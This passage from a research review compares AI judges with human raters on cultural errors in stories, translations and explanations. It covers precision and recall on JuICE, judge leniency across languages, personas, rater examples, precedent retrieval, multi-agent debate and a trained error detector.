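F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only if both are high. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.51.

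| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

*Selected judges from JuICE.*

Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma marked fewer passages but were right more often. Gemini 3 Flash found more errors but also raised more unmatched flags. GPT-5.4 mini, a later model in the same line as SAGE's judge, found less than a quarter of the errors.

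The two leaders may have scored higher partly because earlier Gemini and GPT models helped write the answer key. When the researchers counted only the errors that people had found, no judge caught more than 48% of them. Gemma had the highest F1 on this set, at 0.26, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.25 each. The drop in F1 makes the judges look weaker than they are, because a correct flag counts as wrong here if only a model had found the error. This doesn't affect recall, so the 48% figure is more useful.

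Among the six best judges, recall was 0.38 to 0.69 for cultural inaccuracies, 0.28 to 0.47 for errors of specificity, 0.25 to 0.55 for connotation and 0.19 to 0.31 for missing context. Missing context may be so hard to detect because an omission leaves no suspicious phrase to notice. The gap between thick and thin errors was smaller for weaker models. Across 14 models, average recall was only 3 to 10 percentage points lower for thick errors than for thin ones, depending on the country and language, and judges missed many thin errors too.

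AI judges show signs of the same weakness when assessing translations. In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), only a small share of a GPT-5.4 judge's complaints were about the culturally loaded passages.

The judges' average F1 was lowest for American texts (0.21) and highest for Bangladeshi texts in Bengali (0.42), probably because the texts contained different kinds of errors. About 70% of the errors that people found in the American texts were thick, while the Bengali texts had many simple language mistakes. The scores therefore can't show which culture a judge knows best. Four models built for Korean or Southeast Asian languages did no better than the strongest general models, even in those languages.

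### Flags that match no error

More than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's flags matched nothing in the answer key, but no annotator reviewed these unmatched flags. Some may be real errors that everyone missed, and others may concern passages on which the annotators disagreed, because a single objection was enough to remove an error from the key.

In the second stage of the annotation, people reviewed the flags by GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro and accepted 84% to 93% on average, depending on the country and language. Unless the newer models are much less accurate, many of their unmatched flags probably also point to real errors. However, people may have been too generous to the models, because they accepted only 64% to 87% of one another's marks. The errors the models flagged may have been more obvious, or the models' explanations more persuasive.

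The matching rule also affects the results. It compares the words in the two marked passages and requires an overlap of more than a fifth:

overlap = words in both passages / words in either passage

The annotated passage about jasmine, "The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace", has nine words. A judge that flagged only "jasmine" would have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11, and get no credit, while one that flagged all nine words would get full credit even if it did so because it thought jasmine had no scent. On average, the overlap rule's decisions agreed fairly well (F1 of 0.79) with those of a model that compared the explanations.

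### True facts in the wrong place

The researchers also tried ordinary fact-checking. A program extracted cultural claims from the responses and looked for evidence, and they counted each unsupported claim as an error. The F1 score was 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search, lower than any of the ten judges' scores.

The search found support for claims in 2,122 sentences that native speakers had marked as wrong. One response correctly defined *han*, a Korean idea of collective grief and sorrow, but used it to describe funerals, as if it referred specifically to mourning the dead. The search confirmed the definition but couldn't show that the response had misused the term.

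### A list of error types in the prompt

*JuICE* also includes an experiment that resembles a bias-check round, in which the researchers added definitions and examples of the error types to the judge's prompt. The judge used this guidance while it read a response, not in a later review of its own work. For Gemma 4 31B, the average results over four versions of the prompt were:

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
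|---|---|---|---|
| General request to find errors | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| With examples of thin errors only | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| With definitions of all types | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| With definitions and examples of all types | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The full guidance raised recall by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones, but lowered precision by almost eight points. Recall of thick errors rose by 12 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 for Gemini 3 Flash, averaged over the kinds of guidance, but each model's precision fell by about four points and its overall F1 score fell slightly. Part of that loss may again come from real errors that were missing from the key.

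SAGE's questions could have a similar effect, helping the judge notice more thick errors but also leading it to raise more doubtful objections. The choice of questions may matter, since Gemma's recall fell for four of the five thick types when it had seen only thin errors. SAGE's cultural check asks about invented details and unsupported claims but not about connotation or missing context, so the judge may pay less attention to them. However, the drop in overall recall was tiny, and nobody has tested SAGE's questions in this way.

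### Stories for five African communities

A judge could overlook many individual errors and still give a story a reasonable score. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in August with 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes, which language models had written for five African communities. Nineteen members of those communities and five judges scored the stories from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted local life. The judges were GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and two versions of Qwen 3.5.

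| Community | Raters | Raters' average score | Agreement between raters | Correlation with judges | Judges' average minus raters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 65.6 | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 57.4 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 76.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 24.5 | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
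| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 62.8 | 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

*Agreement is the intraclass correlation for a single rater, where 1 is perfect. From Ochieng and colleagues.*

The judges ranked the Luo stories almost as the raters did. For the AmaXhosa stories, no correlation between judges and raters was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The two AmaXhosa raters agreed with each other as well as the Luo raters did, so human disagreement doesn't explain the difference. But with only two AmaXhosa raters, their average depends heavily on each person's taste.

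For the Xichangana stories, the correlations mean little, because the raters gave almost every story a low score and the small differences in their scores were inconsistent. It is much clearer that the judges scored the stories higher than the raters did. The judges' average scores were in the 60s, which on the shared scale means broadly aligned with the community. The raters' average was 24.5, which means some cultural markers are present but weakly integrated.

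The raters' comments suggest which errors the judges missed. The Xichangana stories were in Portuguese, and one rater noticed that the frequent gerunds sounded Brazilian. Another objected that nobody would wear a hat to a medical consultation, because it would be disrespectful. A judge that recognised fluent Portuguese and a plausible clinic might miss both errors.

Some of the stories also contained fabricated details. One described *umxhentso*, a traditional Xhosa dance, as food. Others gave Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa characters *sadza*, a Zimbabwean dish. A bias-check question about invented customs might catch the *umxhentso* error. It would be less useful for a story without specific details, which one AmaXhosa rater called "a story anybody from any culture could narrate".

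Ochieng and colleagues also compared the passages that people and a judge marked as culturally relevant. The judge was more consistent than the people, but it consistently marked different words. Its marks from two runs matched with an F1 of 0.78, while people's marks matched one another's with an F1 of 0.42. The judge's marks matched the human marks with an F1 of only 0.22, even when partial overlaps counted.

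### Explanations of Igbo customs

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, October 2026) asks models to explain the customs and proverbs of the Igbo of southern Nigeria, so the judge has to assess cultural knowledge directly. Some questions concern mourning, such as why a family may bury a child without mourning rites. The answer depends on the belief in *ogbanje*, children who in Igbo tradition die and return to the same family again and again.

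An Igbo linguist and an AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 1,238 answers from 0 to 2 on four qualities:

| Quality | Linguist's average | Judge's average | Agreement (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural accuracy | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Cultural richness | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Language | 1.49 | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| Fit with the situation | 0.77 | 1.56 | 0.26 |

The judge gave higher scores than the linguist on every measure, and their scores were close only for language. For fit with the situation, the judge scored the answers 0.8 points higher but ranked them in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.88). For cultural accuracy, the two rankings had little in common.

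The judge may be lenient because a model that can't explain a custom will have difficulty recognising a wrong explanation of it. When Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the questions itself, the linguist rated only 26% of its explanations fully correct, though this was far more than for any other model.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model. A single linguist provided all the human scores, so nobody knows how far another Igbo reader would have agreed. The linguist also gave each answer the same score for accuracy as for richness, so these two comparisons are almost one. But a difference in strictness is unlikely to fully explain the disagreement between the linguist and the judge, because they agreed closely about language.

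For most of the models, cultural accuracy was about as poor in English as in Igbo. Similarly, in *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), translating riddles into English for five of the communities that models found hardest closed only about a fifth of the gap with communities whose languages have plenty of digital text, though the translations may have lost some clues. Having a story in English, as SAGE's judge always does, doesn't give a model the cultural knowledge it needs.

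### Identical answers in 23 languages

The judges were too generous to the Xichangana stories and the Igbo explanations, although imposing their own cultural norms would usually be expected to make them too harsh. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (July 2026) that language alone can make judges generous. They used questions and answers professionally translated from English into 22 other languages. Because the content was the same in all 23 languages, an unbiased judge would have given the same scores.

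Four judges (Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B) scored the answers from 1 to 5. Their average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest scores, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Languages with less text on the web generally scored higher. Two newer models showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.55 to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.71 to 1.28 for Qwen3-32B, depending on the type of question.

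The usual tests don't reveal this bias, because a judge can correctly choose the better of two Hindi answers and the better of two French ones while scoring both Hindi answers too high. The bias matters when users apply one pass mark to every language. Zhou and colleagues also tested reward models, which output a score without any text and are mainly used to train other models. With the pass mark at the middle of all the scores, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

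Zhou and colleagues suspected that models give higher scores when they are less certain what good writing looks like in a language. They describe a score as the sum of four parts:

score = quality of the content + β × uncertainty + language effect + noise

Uncertainty here is the answer's total surprisal, a measure of how improbable its words are under the model, and β is the weight on that surprisal. A language's average surprisal predicted its average reward score well, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But language still made a difference when surprisal was controlled for, so uncertainty can't be the full explanation. Within a single language, higher-surprisal answers to chat questions tended to score lower, so an unusual story in English won't necessarily score higher for being unfamiliar.

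Subtracting a fixed amount for each language reduced the differences between languages in the share of passing answers by 61% on average. This correction would not help with a Japanese story in English translation, because the judge scores it as an English text. If the judge scored the original instead, it could be too lenient towards Japanese text and also penalise emotional restraint. These errors might offset each other, making the final score look fair.

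*MM-Eval* (2024), an earlier study, found a different pattern. Scores for languages with less digital text moved towards the middle of the scale, so judges overrated poor answers and underrated good ones. If that also happened with fiction, judges would underrate the best stories in such languages the most.

### Newer judges and narrower questions

Judges agree more closely with people when the question is narrower. In *ScopeBench* (November 2026), GPT-5.5 sorted 200 responses about cultural norms into appropriate, evasive and harmful. Its kappa with the agreed human labels was 0.72, close to the 0.78 between two human annotators. In *CulSTAR* (November 2026), GPT-5.5 checked whether conversations in ten languages respected specific cultural requirements, and it matched the human labels 81% of the time. Both papers gave the judge the categories or requirements to check. In *JuICE*, the same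 model had to find the errors itself, and it found about half of them.

Judges can be biased in either direction, even on narrow questions. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two judges from the Gemma and Qwen families decided whether responses followed a documented norm. They agreed with people about 86% of the time, and the judge was stricter in about 86% of the disagreements.

None of these comparisons includes a judge newer than GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's latest model. Its successors may recognise more thick errors, but they will still be compared with readers who disagree with one another. In *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026), five people in each of 12 countries judged whether an AI had behaved badly in a series of short scenes. In scenes that invoked a stereotype, most Nigerian, Pakistani and Filipino annotators saw clear bias, while those elsewhere saw little or none.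 Of the four AI judges tested, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed most with the national majorities, with a weighted kappa of 0.63. All four did best in countries where the annotators agreed with one another.

An AI judge may agree poorly with readers because it lacks cultural knowledge or because the readers disagree among themselves. Lee and colleagues, who compared judges with American and Chinese raters, recommend reporting results separately for each culture's raters. Even a group of raters from one country can be too broad. A reader from Java might find the scent of jasmine ominous in a story that seems peaceful to a reader from another Indonesian island.

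## Personas, examples, question lists and debate as alternatives

A bias-check round begins after the judge has measured a text by some standard. Developers can instead try to change that standard in advance by giving the judge a cultural identity, other people's ratings or a list of experts' questions. They can also replace the single judge with a panel of simulated cultures, or train a model to find cultural errors.

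Prompting a model to take on a culture is the oldest of these ideas. In early studies, researchers gave models questionnaires about values and compared the answers with those of people in different countries. They also tried writing the prompt in the local language. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese prompts mostly shifted the bias towards East Asian customs, which 38% to 48% of the answers favoured, while 8% to 14% still favoured Western ones. These studies examined what models answer, which may differ from how they judge.

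### Personas for judges

The main test of personas on judges is VOIR DIRE, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues built for *Jury Duty* in June 2026. It has 626 pictures of food, clothing and buildings, half American and half mainland Chinese, each with a question that calls for a rating from 1 to 5. Five American and five Chinese raters agreed well within their own group (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the correlation between the two groups was −0.12. Both groups recognised which culture each picture belonged to, so they disagreed about its merits rather than what it showed.

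Lee and colleagues selected the items to produce such disagreement. For example, they rejected a picture of a navy suit, paired with a question about how appropriate it was for a law firm, because both groups gave it high ratings. The correlation therefore doesn't measure how much Americans and Chinese people disagree in general.

Six judges rated the pictures: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout from American developers, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash from Chinese ones. They had to answer with a single digit, so a bias-check round would have had no rationale to examine.

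| Average distance from | American pictures | Chinese pictures |
|---|---|---|
| American raters | 0.87 | 1.83 |
| Chinese raters | 1.10 | 0.94 |

*Distances in points on the 5-point scale, from Lee and colleagues.*

On the Chinese pictures, the judges were much closer to the Chinese raters, the opposite of the Western lean that researchers usually expect and that SAGE's checks look for. The judges could have ended up there without adopting Chinese norms, because they rarely gave low scores. Depending on the model, only 6% to 16% of their ratings were a 1 or a 2. Even on the 213 items that the American raters put at 2 or below, only 10% to 24% of the judges' ratings were that low. A judge that scores this way will end up near whichever group rates a picture higher, which for the Chinese pictures was the Chinese group. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of the lean depends on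 which items they chose.

The personas were short instructions to respond as a typical American or Chinese person. Some versions added an age range, favourite social media and languages. To measure their effect, Lee and colleagues placed each judge on a scale from −1 (the Chinese raters' view) to +1 (the American raters' view). For Chinese pictures, the average was −0.35 over all prompts and −0.20 with an American persona. Only Llama 4 Scout scored above zero, at +0.13.

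Matching the persona to the culture of the picture helped, with an average error of 0.81 points compared with 1.09 for a mismatched persona. The extra biographical details and the language of the prompt made almost no difference. The developer's country made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

Personas failed mainly at the bottom of the scale. Even the most effective American persona raised the share of low ratings on those 213 items to only 22% to 27%. For Chinese pictures, the lowest average error by any judge was 1.26 points against the American ratings and 0.68 against the Chinese ratings.

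Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges avoid low scores and, as a separate fault, lean towards one culture even after a persona has partly corrected the avoidance. The cultural lean is hard to establish as a separate fault from these results, because most of the missing low scores were still missing under the American persona, and their absence could explain some or all of the remaining lean.

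For the fishing-village story, a persona might tell the judge to read as someone from the region. This targets projection, but it doesn't teach the judge the region's customs, and the judge may fall back on a cliché. Putting the relevant norm in the prompt is more precise, though someone has to document the norm first. The two judges in *The Culture Within* worked this way, and neither approved a response that a human annotator considered a violation.

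### Examples from the raters

Lee and colleagues also tried beginning each prompt with five examples of how people had rated other pictures, one for each score from 1 to 5. In principle this addresses both faults, because the examples show the judge what a 1 looks like and whose taste to follow.

Giving the judges examples made their lean worse. They gave no more low ratings to the Chinese pictures than before, but the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. Their position on the cultural scale moved from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44. The results were similar whether the examples came from American or Chinese raters.

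The shift follows from the judge's higher ratings. Suppose the American raters give a picture 2.0, the Chinese raters give it 4.5 and the judge gives it 3.8. If the examples raise the judge's rating to 3.9, its distance from the American raters grows from 1.8 to 1.9 points and its distance from the Chinese raters shrinks from 0.7 to 0.6. The measured changes were similarly small, 0.04 to 0.09 points in each direction.

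Lee and colleagues didn't test why the ratings rose. One possible reason is that each example had a score but no explanation, so the examples could show that a meal had received a 1 but not what the rater disliked about it. Examples also weakened the effect of the personas. With an American persona alone, the judges' figure was −0.20, and adding examples moved it back to between −0.30 and −0.37.

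These results come from pictures, most of them made by an image generator. In a repeat with 60 real photographs, the judges again leaned towards the Chinese raters on Chinese items, but less strongly. The ten raters were aged 24 to 30 and familiar with both cultures, so the two groups were probably more alike than typical Americans and Chinese people are.

Judges are often lenient with texts too, as they were with the Xichangana health stories. In *DIWALI* (2025), two small models gave texts adapted for Indian readers higher marks for cultural relevance than five human raters did. This leniency is a problem for a bias check whose questions mostly give the judge reasons to raise a score. A judge that already avoids 1s and 2s also needs prompting to mark down a thin story.

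### Choosing similar examples

Lee and colleagues did not choose examples for their similarity to the picture in question. Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue in *DA-RAC* that similarity makes examples useful. They call a judge's examples precedents, as in law, and warn that a precedent from the wrong background can lead the judge to misread a work.

DA-RAC keeps a library of past comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. For each new comparison, it finds the five nearest precedents and puts them in the prompt. The full design combines two distances:

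distance = α × difference in meaning + (1 − α) × difference in structure

The second part compares how the texts connect causes, contrasts and conditions, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Each precedent then gets a weight proportional to e^(−λ × distance), so a higher λ favours the nearest precedents more. With λ = 1, a precedent at distance 0.2 counts about one and a half times as much as one at 0.6.

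| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| None, with written criteria | 74.7% | 64.0% |
| Random | 52.0% | 76.0% |
| Deliberately varied | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| Nearest | 91.3% | 84.7% |

*Share of correct choices on 50 comparisons, averaged over three runs. From Wu and colleagues.*

Random examples hurt the older model badly but not GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.1, the advantage of the nearest examples over varied ones was not statistically significant. The correct answer in the test was always the same option, so a judge that picked it every time would have scored 100%. The judge might have copied this pattern from the examples, but the random examples had the same pattern and didn't produce the same gain.

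None of the comparisons came from a cultural dataset, and Wu and colleagues present the results only as a test of how much judges depend on examples. The method would also have to change for fiction. Wu and colleagues measured similarity between the instructions given to the judge, but a literary judge gets the same instruction for every story, so all precedents would be equally similar. The search would have to use the stories themselves, or information such as genre and community, which Wu and colleagues recommend adding.

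Even then, the nearest story isn't always the most useful. A search for texts like the widow's story might return sea adventures because they also mention nets and drowned men. A quiet domestic story that Korean readers had rated could be a better guide to a Korean widow's behaviour. Wu and colleagues therefore want communities, critics and artists to choose the precedents, and reviewers to be able to see which ones the judge used. They also suggest having people decide a case when no precedent is near or when the nearest ones conflict.

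### A debate between simulated cultures

Tan and colleagues use five agents with different personas, including a city planner in Amsterdam, a student from Guangzhou and a caterer in Amman. The same model runs all five. Each agent answers a question from its own point of view, then reads the other answers and revises its own, looking for common ground while keeping some differences. Finally, another model call merges the five answers into one.

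They tested this on 100 everyday questions in English and 100 in Chinese, about matters such as food, festivals and etiquette. Other models decided whether each answer favoured a particular culture. With GPT-4o writing the English answers, the share that showed no such preference was:

| Method | Average of eight evaluators | Vote of culturally varied evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 47.6% | 69.0% |
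| Debate without cultural personas | 39.5% | 59.0% |
| Cultural debate | 57.6% | 86.0% |

Personas seem to be essential, since debate without them did worse than a direct answer. In a separate test, 53% of answers were neutral after one round of debate, 80% after two and 64% after three. Tan and colleagues suspect that a third round removes useful cultural detail.

The evaluators are the weak point. Llama 70B rated 10% of the direct answers as neutral, while GLM-4 rated 99% of the same answers as neutral. In DeepSeek-R1's ratings, the cultural debate reduced the share of neutral answers from 30% to 21%. The vote also counted ties as "no bias". No human raters scored the main results, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

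Cultural neutrality is also a doubtful aim for literary judgement. Mentioning dishes from several regions may improve an answer about what to eat at a celebration, but a story about one village needs a reader who understands that village. In the second round, Tan and colleagues have the agents turn culture-specific details into general principles. In the widow's scene, this could reduce the overturned bowl to "people everywhere miss the dead". Stopping before the merger and keeping the agents' separate readings would be more promising, since they might show that a gesture has more than one plausible meaning.

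Panels divided by task don't have this problem, but they don't add cultural perspectives either. *MAS-LitEval* (2025), for instance, assigns different aspects of a literary translation to different agents. If the agents all share one norm of mourning, dividing the work among them won't expose it.

### The professional translators' question list

Literary translators have to recognise what a phrase means to its first readers and what it will mean to new ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LiTransProQA*, drew on translators' expertise to write questions for an AI judge of literary translation. They started with 45 questions on matters such as literary devices, cultural understanding and the author's voice, then cut them to 25 with the help of seven translators' votes. The judge answers these questions for each translation, and its answers determine the score. Weighting the questions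 by the translators' opinions improved the results further.

The method targets a known fault of automatic measures, which tend to reward mechanical accuracy and overrate machine translations. Its correlation with human evaluations was up to 0.07 higher than that of earlier measures. It also did more than 15 percentage points better at ranking professional translations above machine ones.

One of the questions that Zhang and colleagues dropped was about imposing one's own culture on the text, which resembles a projection check. The model answered "yes" 97% of the time, so the question can distinguish at most three translations in a hundred from the rest, whether or not those answers are correct. SAGE's question about applying Western norms could fail in the same way. If the judge nearly always reports applying them, it will revise nearly every story, and if it almost never does, the question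 will have little effect. Wang and Zhou could check for this by counting the judge's answers.

Adding a list of error types to the prompt in *JuICE* helped judges find more thick errors but also led to more unmatched flags, so a longer list isn't necessarily better. Zhang and colleagues add a selection step, in which professionals choose the questions and a test removes those that don't distinguish between texts. A list for short stories would need a similar step with readers from the cultures concerned, because translators' questions partly depend on comparing a text with its original.

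### A model trained to report cultural errors

In *ExCAM*, published in May 2026, Leiter, Song and colleagues trained models specifically to find cultural errors. ExCAM marks the faulty passage, names the type of error, rates its severity and explains it. A text loses one point for each minor error and five for each major one.

The training and test data came from nine existing collections, including quizzes about everyday life and opinion surveys. Leiter and colleagues treated the verified answers in these collections as correct and created about 20,000 faulty versions, using wrong quiz answers or errors inserted by another model. The best version of ExCAM, based on Gemma 3 27B, correctly decided whether a text contained an error about 80% of the time, compared with about 66% for Gemma without this training and 50% for guessing. On smaller samples, ExCAM did significantly better than GPT-5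 on six of the nine collections, though GPT-5 was better on long answers in several languages.

In the tests with wrong quiz answers, ExCAM flagged 72% of the faulty texts and 13% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 10 out of 100 rationales contained an error, ExCAM would flag about seven of the faulty rationales and about twelve of the correct ones.

ExCAM may misjudge stories with ironic narrators, who may say the opposite of what a culture believes. When Leiter and colleagues left a collection about irony out of the training, ExCAM did no better than chance on it. ExCAM may also favour majority opinion. In one of its examples, the most common Malaysian answer to a survey question is "Not too well", and ExCAM marks "Not well at all" as an error. It could similarly treat a widow who grieves differently from her neighbours as an author's mistake.

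### Cost, target and human input

| Remedy | Main target | Extra work for each text | Human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-check round | Errors named in the questions | One more response | Writing the questions |
| Persona | Projection | A few lines in the prompt | Almost none |
| Raters' examples | Projection and misuse of the scale | Five examples in the prompt | Ratings from each group |
| Nearest examples | Misleading precedents | A search and five examples | A library of human judgements |
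| Cultural debate | Reliance on one culture | Eleven responses instead of one | Writing the personas |
| Translators' questions | Neglect of literary quality | Answers to 25 questions | Professionals who choose and weight the questions |
| ExCAM | False or inappropriate cultural claims | One response from a trained model | Verified data for training |

A persona takes less compute than a bias-check round and works even if the judge gives no reasons, but it can't respond to a particular mistake. Personas, bias-check rounds and debates between copies of one model give the judge no new information about the culture. Raters' examples and a well-chosen library provide such information, but VOIR DIRE shows that a judge may not use it as intended.

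Most of these remedies do little against fabricated details. A Korean persona may even make an invented Korean custom sound more convincing. ExCAM could flag some false customs, but a search for evidence would be easier to verify. Neither method replaces a comparison with the story.

### One score or several

A bias-check round ends with one corrected score for each criterion. This suits developers, who need a single number to rank stories or train a model. It also makes sense where answers can be checked. Whether the villagers in a story burn nets, for example, doesn't need separate American and Korean verdicts. In *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen and colleagues found that AI judges agreed with people on whether an answer was right about as closely as people agreed with one another (a kappa of roughly 0.8 in both cases).

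Some researchers use a single human standard for questions of culture more generally. *CURE* (2025) compares a judge with three annotators on 400 responses, finds correlations of 0.72 to 0.81, and describes the judge as a reliable proxy for human evaluation. But the judge and the annotators disagreed strongly on 78 of the responses, and in about a third of these the judge had missed an unstated cultural priority in a conflict between norms.

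*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) treats disagreement among raters from the United States, the European Union and Eastern Europe as a sign of equally valid perspectives, but combines their ratings into a median. On a five-point scale, the raters differed from one another by 0.50 to 1.20 points on average, while the models' combined score differed from the median by only 0.33 to 0.59. Because a median usually lies between the ratings of people who disagree, an AI judge can score close to it without matching any rater's view.

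Lee and colleagues reject this approach for questions of taste. They recommend comparing a judge separately with each reference pool, meaning a group of human raters from one culture. They consider a judge that correlates at 0.50 with American raters and 0.10 with Chinese raters to be leaning American, not a fairly good judge of human preference. They call measuring such a judge against only one pool "a category error".

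Results from other countries support them. Ayad and colleagues asked people in 12 countries 11 questions about AI behaviour. Only one question got the same majority answer in every country, and on four, the majorities in some countries gave opposite answers to those in others. The judges' answers varied less between countries than the people's did.

Separate reporting is difficult too, because someone has to decide which groups count and each pool needs enough raters. Five people, as in VOIR DIRE, can reveal a large gap but are too few to represent a country.

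Lee and colleagues recommend a way to test a judge. Giving each story several scores would go further, but personas can't yet produce those scores reliably. If a judge can't reproduce American raters' low opinion of a Chinese meal, researchers shouldn't trust it to simulate those raters' opinion of a Chinese story. The scores would have to come from people, or from judges that researchers had already tested against each pool of raters.

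Suppose readers from the widow's region give her scene 4.5 for affective complexity and American readers give it 2.5. The average of 3.5 describes neither group. If the bias check raises a judge's score from 2.5 to 4.5, it replaces the American reading with the local one, which is a correction only if the purpose was to judge the scene as local readers would. An editor who wants to know how an American audience will receive the translation can legitimately use the 2.5, as long as it is labeled as an American reading.
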